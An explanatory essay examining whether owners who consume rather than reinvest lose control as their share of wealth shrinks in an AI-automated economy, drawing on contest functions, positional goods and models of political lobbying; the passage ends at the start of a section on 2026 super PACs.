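# Absolute and relative wealth: whether owners who consume lose control as their share shrinks

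## How can an owner grow richer and still lose ground?

Absolute wealth is the amount an owner has. Relative wealth is how that amount compares with what everyone else has, and its simplest measure is the owner's share, which is the owner's wealth divided by the total wealth of all owners. The two often rise and fall together, but an owner's wealth can grow while its share shrinks. Someone whose income doubles can buy twice as much bread, whatever his neighbours earn. But if his neighbours started with the same income and theirs tripled, he will now lose auctions to them that he used to have an even chance of winning.

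The distinction between absolute and relative wealth matters for the future of AI because some writers expect AI to make fortunes grow very fast and at very unequal rates. An owner might become many times richer yet have less and less say over what happens, because others have grown richer still. It isn't obvious that the owner would lose influence this way, and the answer may differ between kinds of goods.

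Suppose AI systems and robots do all the work, and every one of them does what its owner wants. An owner (also called a "principal" in the literature) can be a person, a family, a firm, a foundation or a state. Human labour earns almost nothing, so income is the return on capital such as machines, chips, factories and patents. Because the AI systems keep nothing for themselves, any control an owner loses goes to other owners.

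These are large assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi argues that AI systems would probably end up holding the capital themselves, and that it is unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. Assuming that AI is obedient rules out the first problem but not the second, since obedient machines can also carry out an order to seize someone else's property. An owner's "control" depends partly on whether stronger parties continue to respect that owner's property.

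### Why differences in saving compound

For most of economic history, saving alone did not let one fortune keep outgrowing the rest. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital needed labour, much as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. When the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose, so accumulation tended to correct itself. The economist Thomas Piketty argued the opposite in his 2013 book on inequality. Trammell and Patel agree with his critics about the past but think he will be right in the future, when robots can build and run other robots without human labour. Extra capital would then keep earning, and capital's share of all income would climb towards 100 percent.

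After that, inequality depends heavily on who saves. If every owner paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, inequality would settle at some very high level. Trammell and Patel expect saving and returns to differ. The rich have tended to save more, and they can get into investments closed to small savers, such as stakes in private firms. But even if the rich had no such advantages, incomes would keep diverging as long as some people persistently saved more than others, for whatever reason. Those who save less won't catch up by investing more cleverly, because everyone with the same budget for advice gets equally good AI advice.

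They conclude that almost everything ends up with the owners who start richest, save most, commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and take risks roughly as the Kelly rule prescribes. That rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which balances growth against the danger of going bust. Even the requirement that American foundations spend 5 percent of their assets a year would hardly restrain these owners, since returns would probably be many times higher.

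Trammell and Patel therefore advise owners to save almost everything if they care about their place in the future distribution rather than their absolute future budget. An owner that cares only about its budget has no reason to follow this advice, unless a low place in the distribution eventually shrinks that budget or limits what the owner can do with it.

### Two owners over twenty years

Suppose two owners, A and B, each start with 100 and earn 30 percent a year on their capital, a rate invented for illustration. A is a *consuming owner*, which spends a large part of its return on its own ends. It spends half, so its wealth grows 15 percent a year. B is a *reinvesting owner*, which reinvests nearly all of its return. It spends 2 of the 30 percentage points, so its wealth grows 28 percent a year.

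| Years | A's wealth | B's wealth | A's share | A spends over the next year | B spends over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 15 | 2 |
| 10 | 405 | 1,180 | 25.5% | 61 | 24 |
| 20 | 1,640 | 13,940 | 10.5% | 246 | 279 |
| 40 | 26,800 | 1,943,000 | 1.4% | 4,020 | 38,900 |

After 20 years A is 16 times richer, but its share has fallen from 50 percent to 10.5 percent. B took nothing from A. A's share fell only because its wealth grew by 15 percent a year while B's grew by 28 percent. The ratio of A's wealth to B's therefore fell by about a tenth each year (1.15 divided by 1.28 is roughly 0.90), and at that pace it halves every six and a half years.

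In return for its falling share, A lives better at first. But after 19 years, 2 percent of B's fortune is more than 15 percent of A's, so from then on B also spends more than A. If A stopped spending altogether in year 20 and grew at the full 30 percent, while B carried on as before, A would need about 138 years to match B's fortune. Trammell and Patel say that a family could essentially never recover from a splurge in an automated world, and in this example A comes close to that.

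A's share falls so fast largely because the return is high. With the same habits and a return of 5 percent, it would take about a century to fall to 10.5 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) doubts that returns will stay high. For labour's part of income to vanish, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must forever earn more than savers demand, however much of it there is. Fast progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors will want compensation for that. He thinks capital's part of income could instead rise to 50, 60 or even 70 percent and stop. A would then have wages as well as capital, and the gap between A and B would widen more slowly and might stop short of the extreme, though it would still widen for a long time if both kept their habits.

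### Which goods depend on position

If A wanted only goods that factories can make in any quantity, it could ignore B, because it can buy 16 times as many of them as before. B matters when A wants goods whose supply does not grow with the economy. The economist Fred Hirsch named these *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued in one chapter, "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity," that no amount of growth can satisfy everybody's wish for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

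Hirsch never clearly defined positional goods. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs a definition of them as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Old Master paintings are the extreme case, and suburban land is a milder one. Because supply can't grow to meet demand, access depends on how people rank in something else, usually wealth. If two houses come up for sale in a sought-after neighbourhood, the two highest bidders get them, and the third bidder misses out even if she is twice as rich as last year.

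A positional good, then, is one that an owner can have more of only if others have less. Tyssedal points out that this zero-sum description is slightly too strong for goods in *nearly* fixed supply, since builders can usually add a few more houses. How much the supply can grow will affect how far the price of a scarce resource rises as bidders get richer.

People use the word "positional" for at least three things, and only some of them bear on control:

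- **Goods wanted for status.** Robert Frank, whose usage most economists follow, calls a good positional when its value depends heavily on comparison with others of its kind. A large house impresses less on a street of larger ones.
- **Goods in fixed supply.** This is Hirsch's class. Access to the seashore is valuable even to someone who envies nobody, and there is only so much shore.
- **Goods awarded by contest.** A court verdict or an elected office goes to whoever prevails over the other side. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift apply "positional" to the means of winning, such as legal representation, whose worth depends on how much of it one has compared with others. (A contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning, makes that dependence exact.)

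Lower status can hurt an owner without reducing its control. A may resent B's fortune, and the resentment is a real loss, but A can still do everything it could do before. Zvi has this kind of loss in mind when he says he would happily take a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people own galaxies. But fixed supply and contests can reduce control. If B outbids A for the land that A's factories need, or defeats A in a lawsuit over who owns the factories, A can no longer do some things it could do before. Zvi accepts a version of this worry, writing that the good counterargument to his own indifference is that enough wealth soon becomes power.

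These goods may also matter more as everything else gets cheaper. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that zero-sum contests over position become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet basic needs, and that capitalist institutions may be poorly suited to managing these contests.

### Is power itself positional?

The economist Ugo Pagano defines positional goods more strictly than Hirsch does. In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, he sorts goods by how one person's consumption affects everybody else's. With a private good such as bread, others consume none of what I eat. With a public good such as street lighting, others consume the same amount as I do. With a pure positional good, others consume an equal negative amount, just as a football team's three-point lead is its rival's three-point deficit. Pagano considers power positional because nobody can dominate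 unless somebody else submits. National security can be both a public good among the citizens of one country and a positional good between that country and its rival.

He excludes Hirsch's naturally scarce goods from the category for the same reason. People can enjoy a beautiful resort without making anyone else's consumption negative. People of equal wealth might well share the resort equally, but if they had equal power over one another, they would have almost no power.

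Pagano also suggests a motive for B's thrift. He argues that the desire for comfort is limited because people can only enjoy so much, while the desire for position has no limit because a rival can cancel any lead by accumulating more. An owner that wants wealth for power may therefore never reach a point where it would rather spend.

If Pagano is right, power over others adds up to zero, so B can gain it only at someone else's expense. But it does not follow that wealth decides who has power, let alone that each owner gets power in proportion to its share. Pagano holds that the connection between wealth and power varies between societies. In agrarian societies, birth fixed power and status, which determined who could become wealthy, while in industrial societies the causation runs mostly from wealth to power. An economy of obedient machines might follow either pattern, or neither.

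Control also includes being able to carry out one's own projects with one's own means, which doesn't require dominating anyone. After 20 years A can run 16 times as many machines as at the start, so it has more of this kind of control than ever, provided that B leaves it alone and A can still get whatever the machines run on.

### From relative to absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how humanity might lose influence without any AI revolt, names the two conditions. In the economy, *relative disempowerment* is when people keep significant wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms but progressively lose relative influence. *Absolute disempowerment* is when they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. A in year 20 would be a clear case of relative disempowerment, if economic influence depends on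 share of wealth.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways in which a relative loss could become an absolute one. Richer parties may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. Producers may shift to serving richer buyers and let the supply chains for goods that humans use lapse. Markets may become too fast and complicated for people to take part in. Economic power can also buy policy and shape public opinion, which then bring in more economic power.

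Their paper sets humans in general against AI systems that command a growing part of the world's resources. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, questions that framing. The notes argue that if AI systems do what people want, capital income still goes to human owners, and the likely result is that power concentrates among a few people rather than that all humans lose it. That seems right for a world of obedient AI, but A may not be one of those few. Some of the paper's mechanisms work just as well when A takes the place of "humans" and B takes the place of "AI systems". A landowner who is being outbid is in the same position whether the higher bid comes from a machine or a person, and B can lobby a government as well as any AI system could.

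Other mechanisms look weaker. A has its own obedient AI to follow the markets, and with 1,640 units of capital, A could probably keep its own supply chains going if it still had land, energy and safety from attack.

What happens to A therefore depends on its access to a few particular goods: political influence, bargaining leverage, land and energy, computing power, physical security and the resources of space. Access to each may depend on how much wealth an owner has or on its share of the total. A's wealth is 1,640 and rising, but its share is 10.5 percent and falling.

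## When does the outcome depend on shares, and when on amounts?

We can test whether A's access to a particular thing depends on its amount of wealth or on its share by supposing that every owner's resources grow tenfold, which leaves everyone's share the same. If A still gets exactly what it got before, only relative wealth matters for that thing. Otherwise, amounts matter too.

If everyone's wealth rises tenfold, only the price changes at an auction for a single seafront house. But someone who had 1,000 and needs a medical treatment costing 5,000 can now pay for it, provided its price hasn't also risen tenfold. Whether the outcome depends on shares or amounts can therefore depend on what else grows along with wealth. A house that owners are fighting over stays the same, whereas the power to tax the economy becomes more valuable as the economy grows.

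### Contest functions

A contest function turns each side's spending, which can be money, labour or weapons, into a chance of winning. Economists use these functions to model lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races, advertising and wars (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Contest Functions*). If the prize is divisible, the chance of winning can instead represent each side's share of it.

The best-known version is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking (spending that aims to capture wealth rather than create it). If A spends a and B spends b, then:

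A's chance of winning = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m, the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. Multiplying both a and b by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so A's chance stays the same and depends only on shares.

How much shares count depends on m. Suppose A and B both spend everything they have in year 20, when B has about 8.5 times as much as A. At m = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of money buys one ticket, so A, with 10.5 percent of the money, wins 10.5 percent of the time. A wins about 25 percent of the time at m = 0.5 and only 1.4 percent at m = 2. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a coin toss that spending can't influence, and as m grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win.

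Anyone who uses the ratio form has already assumed that the contest passes the test of multiplying by ten, so the form isn't evidence that real contests depend on shares. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which assumptions lead to it. One is that the odds between any two contestants don't depend on what third parties spend. Another is that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, a property that *New contest success functions* (2014) calls scale invariance.

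### When the gap counts

Skaperdas also considered a different assumption, that *adding* the same amount to everybody's effort changes nothing. This leads to the difference form, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer had proposed as an alternative to Tullock's formula. Here the gap between the two sides counts:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

The number k sets how much each unit of the gap matters. If k = 1, A spends 2 and B spends 3, A wins 27 percent of the time. If both spend ten times as much, A's share of the spending is still 40 percent, but the gap grows from 1 to 10 and A's chance of winning drops to about 1 in 22,000. Under this formula, growth at a constant ratio hurts the poorer side. A's position is worse than that, because its share of wealth is falling while the gap between its wealth and B's widens from zero to 12,300 over the first 20 years.

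Jia and colleagues use different kinds of luck to explain why a contest might follow the ratio form or the difference form. Suppose each side's performance depends on its effort and on luck, and the better performance wins. If luck *multiplies* effort, so that its effect grows with effort, the result can be the ratio form. If luck is *added* to effort, the result can be the difference form. Added luck stays the same size as the gap in effort grows, so eventually it can't make the poorer side win. A judge's mood might be luck of this kind, if it sways a verdict by the same amount however much the litigants spend on lawyers.

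In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) gave other reasons for preferring the difference form in some settings. Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends anything, so neither side can ever safely spend nothing. He thought this fitted idealized battles, where both sides have full information, there is no terrain to hide in and weapons never lose effectiveness. Where there are refuges, or where the winner gets tired or distracted, the loser usually keeps something.

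In one of his examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. Neither side spends anything, and they split the prize evenly. In another, the first side values the prize at 400 and the second at 100. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still gets 6.7 percent of the prize. With more than two rivals, Ewerhart and Sun find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that at most one contestant spends anything unless luck plays only a small part.

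The peaceful outcome depends on the size of the prize, though. When both sides are spending nothing, the first unit either side spends gains it k/4 of the prize. At k = 0.04 that is 1 percent, so fighting is worthwhile once the prize is worth more than 100. If the prize grows tenfold and k stays the same, the peace breaks down.

### When only one's own amount counts

For many purposes, a certain amount of resources, called a threshold, is enough however much others have. In the threshold form, an owner succeeds if it has at least that amount and fails otherwise. Multiplying everybody's resources by ten can only help. If A is above the threshold in year 0, it will be further above it in year 20, regardless of what B has.

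Some contests behave like a threshold at first and like a ratio later. Jia and colleagues describe a formula that allows for a draw, in which nobody gets the prize. With m = 1 it can be written as:

A's chance of winning = a / (s + a + b)

The constant s acts like the spending of a third contestant, "Nature", who never gets richer. For example, the contest could be over a research problem that both owners might fail to solve. If s is 1,000 and both owners spend everything, A's chance of winning rises from 8.3 percent in year 0 to 15.7 percent in year 10, then falls to 9.9 percent in year 20 and 1.4 percent in year 40.

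In the early years both fortunes are small compared with s, so A's main obstacle is the difficulty of the problem, and having more money helps. Later the problem is easy for either of them, and A's main obstacle is B. By year 40 A's chance is almost equal to its share. An owner in A's position could see growth improve its prospects for a decade and wrongly expect this to continue for the next three.

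### How much is worth spending?

Spending everything on a contest is usually a bad idea, because the money has other uses. Letting each side choose how much to spend changes the results a great deal.

Suppose A and B compete under the ratio form with m = 1, for a prize worth V to each of them, and they keep whatever they don't spend. A's expected gain is V × a/(a + b), minus the a that it spends. A should keep adding to its spending until one more unit brings in exactly one more unit of expected prize. Its chance rises at the rate b/(a + b)², so it should stop where

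V × b/(a + b)² = 1

B does the same calculation and stops where V × a/(a + b)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if a = b, and substituting that into either gives a = V/4, so each side spends a quarter of the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, derive the general version, in which each side spends m/4 of the prize for m up to 1.

If the prize is worth 1,000, each side spends 250, wins half the time and comes out 250 ahead on average. B could afford to spend more, but if it doubled its spending to 500, it would win two times in three and come out only 167 ahead. B gains nothing in this contest from the other 13,700 it has in year 20, and A wins half the time with only 10.5 percent of the wealth. The contest uses the ratio form, but the amount A needs to compete on equal terms, 250, doesn't depend on B's wealth.

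Now suppose the prize, V, is worth as much as the whole economy, which in year 20 is 15,575. A has only 1,640, less than a quarter of the prize (about 3,890), so it spends everything. B's best reply is the square root of V × a, minus a, or about 3,410, and A wins about 32 percent of the time. Whenever A runs out of money like this and B doesn't, A's chance of winning is the square root of a/V. For a prize as large as the economy, that is the square root of A's share.

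| Year | A's share | A's chance, prize fixed at 1,000 | A's chance, prize equal to the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 25.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 50% | 32% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 50% | 12% |

So share matters when prizes grow with the economy. A can match B's spending as long as A's share is at least a quarter of the prize's size, measured as a fraction of the economy. In year 20, A can do this for any prize worth up to 42 percent of the economy, and in year 40, for any worth up to about 5 percent. Even when A can't match B, its chance of winning falls more slowly than its share.

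This calculation assumes that the prize is worth the same sum of money to both owners. That is reasonable for a mine or a patent, which either could sell, but less so for a say over the constitution, where a richer owner might be willing to pay more simply because it has more. If A and B value the prize differently, the two equations above imply that they spend in proportion to their valuations. Suppose each owner would give up to a tenth of its wealth for the prize. Then B values it 8.5 times as highly as A and spends 8.5 times as much, so A's chance falls back to 10.5 percent, equal to its share. B may also care more about winning. Pagano's argument that the desire for position has no limit suggests that B would care more if it saves for the sake of power.

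The figure of V/4 doesn't always hold either. Dickson (2020) shows that if extra wealth quickly loses its value to the contestants, their combined spending can exceed the value of a small prize but is less than the value of a large one.

### The paradox of power

A's chances in the table are higher than its share because B has no reason to use its full strength. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer sides in power struggles often gain on richer ones because it is rational for them to fight harder. He thought this helps explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

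Heley (2022) sets out the equations in a worked version also called *The Paradox of Power*. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. What the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the ratio form determines how much of it each side gets.

In the simplest case, the two sides are equally productive, and output is the sum of what they put into production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that both sides then spend the same *amount* on fighting, m/(m + 1) of their average resources, which is a larger share of what the poorer side has. The two sides therefore split the output evenly, however unequal they were at the start.

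Full equalization requires the poorer side to have more than m/(m + 2) of what the richer side has, or a third at m = 1. In year 20 A has less than an eighth of what B has, so it puts everything into fighting. At m = 1 the game is then the same as the contest for a prize equal to the whole economy. B spends about 3,410 on fighting and uses the rest to produce about 10,530, and A takes 32 percent of that. A ends up with 3,410, twice what it started with, and B is left with about half of what it had.

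Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only if decisiveness (m) is high enough. Solving the simple additive model for A and B in year 20 at several values of m gives the following results.

| Decisiveness (m) | A's part if both spend everything on fighting | A's part if both choose between fighting and production |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 32% |
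| 2 | 1.4% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 7% |

A starts with 10.5 percent of the resources, so the paradox holds for A only up to a decisiveness of about 3. The exact threshold depends on how unequal the two sides are and on how production works, but A benefits because B has a better use for its machines than fighting. At m = 2, an all-out fight would leave A with almost nothing, but A ends up with more than its starting share when B prefers to keep most of its machines at work.

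Higher productivity can even be a handicap in these models, because a more productive owner gives up more output for each unit of resources put into fighting. If two owners have equal resources and one is twice as productive, the less productive one wins 59 percent of the time at m = 1.

There are several reasons for A to be cautious about taking comfort from this. In the model, all output is contested and A lives by taking what B produces, whereas A would presumably like to keep its own property and be left alone. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the even split may not hold if production has diminishing returns. They also wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions for conflict, so nobody could say whether m in a given struggle was closer to 1 or to 4.

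The most worrying problem for A is that these are one-off contests. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that winning a fight can change the balance of strength far into the future, whereas a series of short-term settlements doesn't. An owner that cares a lot about the future may therefore prefer open conflict even though settling would leave it better off today. B is such an owner, so it might spend heavily on one fight to stop sharing its output with A for good.

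### Growing a common pie or fighting over it

A and B might also cooperate by both working to make the economy larger, with each threatening to stop if the other started grabbing. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) examines whether this cooperation can last.

In the model, two agents each own a share of a common pie. In every period, each agent either adds a fixed amount to the pie or grabs, which means trying to increase its own share by a fixed step. If only one grabs, it gains a step at the other's expense. If both grab, nothing changes. An agent that adds to the pie gains its own share of the addition, while one that grabs gains a step's worth of the entire pie. As the pie grows, the reward for grabbing increases but the reward for adding doesn't, so each agent switches to grabbing once the pie is large enough. The agent with the smaller share switches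 first because it gets less of whatever it adds.

Suppose each contribution adds 1 to the pie and each successful grab moves 1/64 of the ownership, about 1.6 percentage points. If the agents start with equal shares and a small pie, both stop contributing when the pie reaches about 31. If they start at 25 and 75 percent, the smaller agent starts grabbing at about 15. The larger one keeps contributing alone, losing some of its share each time, until the pie reaches 31 and the shares are equal. After that, both grab forever and neither gains anything. Inequality lasts longer when it starts out more extreme. If the pie starts at 20 with shares of 12.5 and 87.5 percent, it grows to about 38, and the larger agent still has 59 percent when growth stops.

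Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that the agents can't avoid this outcome, however patient they are, even though both would be better off if growth continued. In many repeated games the threat of future punishment sustains cooperation. Here, an agent that grabs can keep what it took, because it can always block further changes by grabbing again. The future growth it puts at risk comes in fixed amounts, which shrink relative to the pie as the pie grows, so beyond some size cooperation must fail. Both agents can foresee that, which removes the reason to cooperate in the period just before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so each agent does only what benefits it immediately.

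Several cited cases fit the mechanism, though each could have other causes. Between 1914 and 1940, cigarette advertising mostly expanded the market for every producer, while in the 1960s the companies turned to taking each other's customers. In the American civil rights movement, new resources from the Kennedy administration in 1961 set off a serious conflict inside the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee over its direction.

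Delgado-Vega and Lee assume that the pie grows by fixed amounts. This is the important assumption for A and B, because their wealth compounds. Delgado-Vega and Lee say that if the pie grows by a percentage instead, lasting cooperation becomes possible at high enough growth rates. They doubt that such growth is realistic, citing research that questions it, but Trammell and Patel expect it in an automated economy. Rules that make grabbing much harder as the pie grows would also help cooperation last, as would punishments that destroy part of the pie.

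Percentage growth also makes the temptation to grab depend on an agent's share rather than on the size of the pie. Suppose each contributor makes the pie 15 percent larger and a grab still moves 1/64 of the ownership. Looking one period ahead, an agent does better by contributing only if its share is above about 12 percent. An agent with 10.5 percent would gain more immediately by grabbing, so it will keep contributing only if it expects cooperation to last and cares enough about the growth it would otherwise lose.

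## Does political influence follow a group's share of the money or the amount?

What A can do with its wealth depends partly on the law. A government could tax A's machines, refuse A permission to build, or give A's land to someone else, and B might pay lobbyists and advertisers to bring that about. Economists have two standard models of how money affects policy. In Gary Becker's model, groups compete for influence, and their relative strength matters. In Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's model, a group gets a policy if it can pay the policy's price, even if nobody else spends anything.

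### Groups that push against each other

Becker set out his model in *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) and extended it with Casey Mulligan in a chapter of *Essays on Government Growth* (Hall and Khoo, 2021). In the model, group A pays taxes that fund a transfer to group B.

Both groups spend money on pressure, which includes lobbying legislators and persuading voters. The size of the transfer depends on both amounts of pressure through an "influence function". Pressure from A shrinks the transfer and pressure from B enlarges it, but each extra unit has less effect than the one before. Becker and Mulligan deliberately leave out the elections, committees and vetoes through which pressure affects the transfer.

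As in the earlier contests, each side spends until one more unit would return less than it costs. But a tax of 1 costs A more than 1, because A also rearranges its affairs to avoid tax. A subsidy of 1 is worth less than 1 to B, because B has to rearrange its affairs to qualify. These losses, called deadweight costs, give A more reason to resist the transfer than B has to push for it. They also rise as the transfer grows, which helps to limit its size.

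Becker and Mulligan keep the influence function general. For example, suppose the function takes the ratio form with m = 1, 100 is at stake, each unit of tax costs A 1.2, and each unit of subsidy is worth 0.8 to B. A then spends 28.8, B spends 19.2, and B receives 40 of the 100. If B becomes twice as good at turning money into pressure, it receives 57. If A also becomes twice as good, B receives 40 again.

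Becker makes the same point in his 1983 article, where he writes that a group's political effectiveness depends mainly on its efficiency relative to other groups, not on its absolute efficiency. His example is free-riding, where members of a group leave the paying to each other. A group that controls free-riding badly can still do well if its rivals control it even worse. Influence in his model also adds up to zero across groups, because a group can only receive what others pay. This makes influence positional, much as Pagano takes power to be.

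### A price for policy

In *Protection For Sale* (1992, final version 1994), Grossman and Helpman model how industries obtain tariffs. Politicians care about the total contributions they collect and the welfare of voters. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy, and the government picks the policy that gives it the best combination of money and public welfare. A lobby with no opponent therefore has to pay an amount equal to the harm its policy does to public welfare, multiplied by the weight that politicians put on welfare.

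Suppose B wants a legal privilege that comes in steps, each worth 10 to B. One step lowers total welfare, including B's gain, by 0.5, two steps by 2 and three by 4.5. If politicians value a unit of welfare five times as much as a unit of contributions, one step costs B 2.5 in contributions, two cost 10 and three cost 22.5. B does best by buying two steps, which leaves it 10 ahead. But if it has only 2.5 to spend, it can afford only one.

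Now multiply every group's budget by ten. The two models give different answers if nothing else grows, and the same answer if everything does.

| What grows tenfold | Becker's model, ratio form | Grossman and Helpman's model, no rival |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets only | B still gets 40 of 100 | B buys two steps instead of one |
| Budgets and everything at stake | B gets 400 of 1,000, still 40 percent | B still buys one step |

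In the first row, Becker's groups have more money but no reason to spend the extra, since the prize hasn't changed. Grossman and Helpman's lobby, B, previously couldn't afford everything it wanted, and now it can. B made all the contributions both times, so its share of the money stayed at 100 percent and only the amount can explain the change.

In the second row, the harm done to the public grows tenfold, so the price of each step does too. Becker and Mulligan's similar result follows from their choice to measure pressure, costs and benefits as fractions of what the economy could produce. So the amount of money matters in its own right when lobbying budgets grow faster than the harm that politicians must be paid to accept. This is the case for a wealthy owner seeking a small favour, such as an exemption for one factory, but not for one seeking a fixed percentage of national income.

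In the price model, influence depends more on relative wealth when lobbies have rivals. Grossman and Helpman show that if lobbies represent the whole population, their offers cancel out and the government chooses free trade, although the lobbies may still have to pay to avoid something worse. Influence also depends on why politicians want money. In Grossman and Helpman's (1994) *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, two parties choose platforms to attract both voters and contributions. The contributions pay for campaigns, and the gap between the parties' spending moves votes, so if A funds one party and B the other, equal increases in their contributions cancel out.

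In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the tariff model with 1983 data on American trade protection. The pattern across industries fitted the model's basic predictions. They also estimated, to their surprise, that the government put many times more weight on welfare than on contributions. If so, harmful policies are expensive to buy, and a lobby needs a large amount of money as well as a lack of rivals. But data from a single year can't show whether those policies stay expensive when some buyers become thousands of times richer.

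### Why so little money is at work

In the basic contest of the previous section, each side spent a quarter of the prize. Actual political spending is a far smaller share of what is at stake. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, point out that the American government bought about $134 billion of defence equipment and services in 2000, while firms and individuals connected with the defence industry gave candidates and parties about $10.6 million, less than 0.01% of that amount. Contracts are worth less to firms than their face value, and contributions leave out the larger sums that firms spend on lobbyists, but neither correction comes close to accounting for the difference.

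They also reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affect legislators' votes. In roughly three out of four cases, the effect was statistically insignificant or the opposite of the one expected. They conclude that most contributions are a form of political participation, which people pay for out of income much as they pay for other things they enjoy, and that few are investments in policy.

Tullock had noticed the same puzzle by 1972. In *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, Hillman and Ursprung (2016) defend his two explanations: free-riding inside interest groups and politicians' fear of voters. His example of the second is a city that wants to reward its bus drivers. Voters would notice a large pay rise, so the city runs unprofitable routes instead, which creates jobs for drivers but wastes money on half-empty buses. The drivers gain less than the city spends, so they have less reason to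 lobby. This explanation works only where voters can punish politicians, so Hillman and Ursprung think it applies more to democracies than to autocracies.

Low spending is also compatible with high returns. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how lobbying changed the chances that Congress would enact particular energy policies. The effect was very small, but the policies were worth so much to the firms that the average return on lobbying was over 130 percent. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated a return of more than $220 for each dollar firms spent lobbying for a single tax break. These are returns on what firms chose to spend. The next dollar might have earned much less, since firms would probably have spent more if they expected it to earn anything like $220.

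### Elections, meetings and laws

Candidates who spend more tend to win more, but donors also like to give to candidates who are likely to win. To separate these effects, Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House*, studied elections between 1972 and 1990 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their talent and charm stayed roughly the same between contests, which made the effect of spending on votes easier to isolate. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, won a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

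That makes a general election hard to buy, which helps A. But the candidates Levitt studied had all run at least one full campaign against the same opponent. Money may do more for candidates voters have never heard of, particularly in a primary, where everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party.

Campaign donations help people get meetings with senior officials. In an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016), a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organization told only some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Those offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for offices told only that the visitors were "local constituents."

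Getting a meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, and the experiment didn't track policy outcomes. But this kind of access is positional, meaning that being a donor helps because most people aren't donors. A member of Congress has limited time, so if every constituent became a donor, most would still have to meet junior staff.

Changing a law is harder than getting a meeting with an official. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington around the turn of the century. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten. The better-funded side won only slightly more often than would be expected by chance. One reason is that both sides tended to include rich and poor groups, so large imbalances in funding were less common than a list of the biggest lobbying budgets would suggest.

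The best-known evidence on the other side is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with the opinions of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the positions of major interest groups. When they considered all three together, the well-off and the interest groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost none.

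Critics have questioned how much this finding means. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of those proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the statistical method would greatly underestimate average citizens' influence even if they had a lot of it. People at the 90th percentile are also much less wealthy than the owners in this discussion, and few of them could fund a campaign by themselves.

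None of these studies separates amounts from shares, because a donor who gives more while others give the same increases both. The closest case to a tenfold rise in every budget is long-run economic growth. Ansolabehere and his colleagues found that American campaign spending had not grown appreciably relative to national income. But the value of what government controls also grew, and in that case both models predict that influence stays about the same.

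### The AI industry's money in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a more recent case, with two well-funded networks of super PACs on opposite sides of one issue. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

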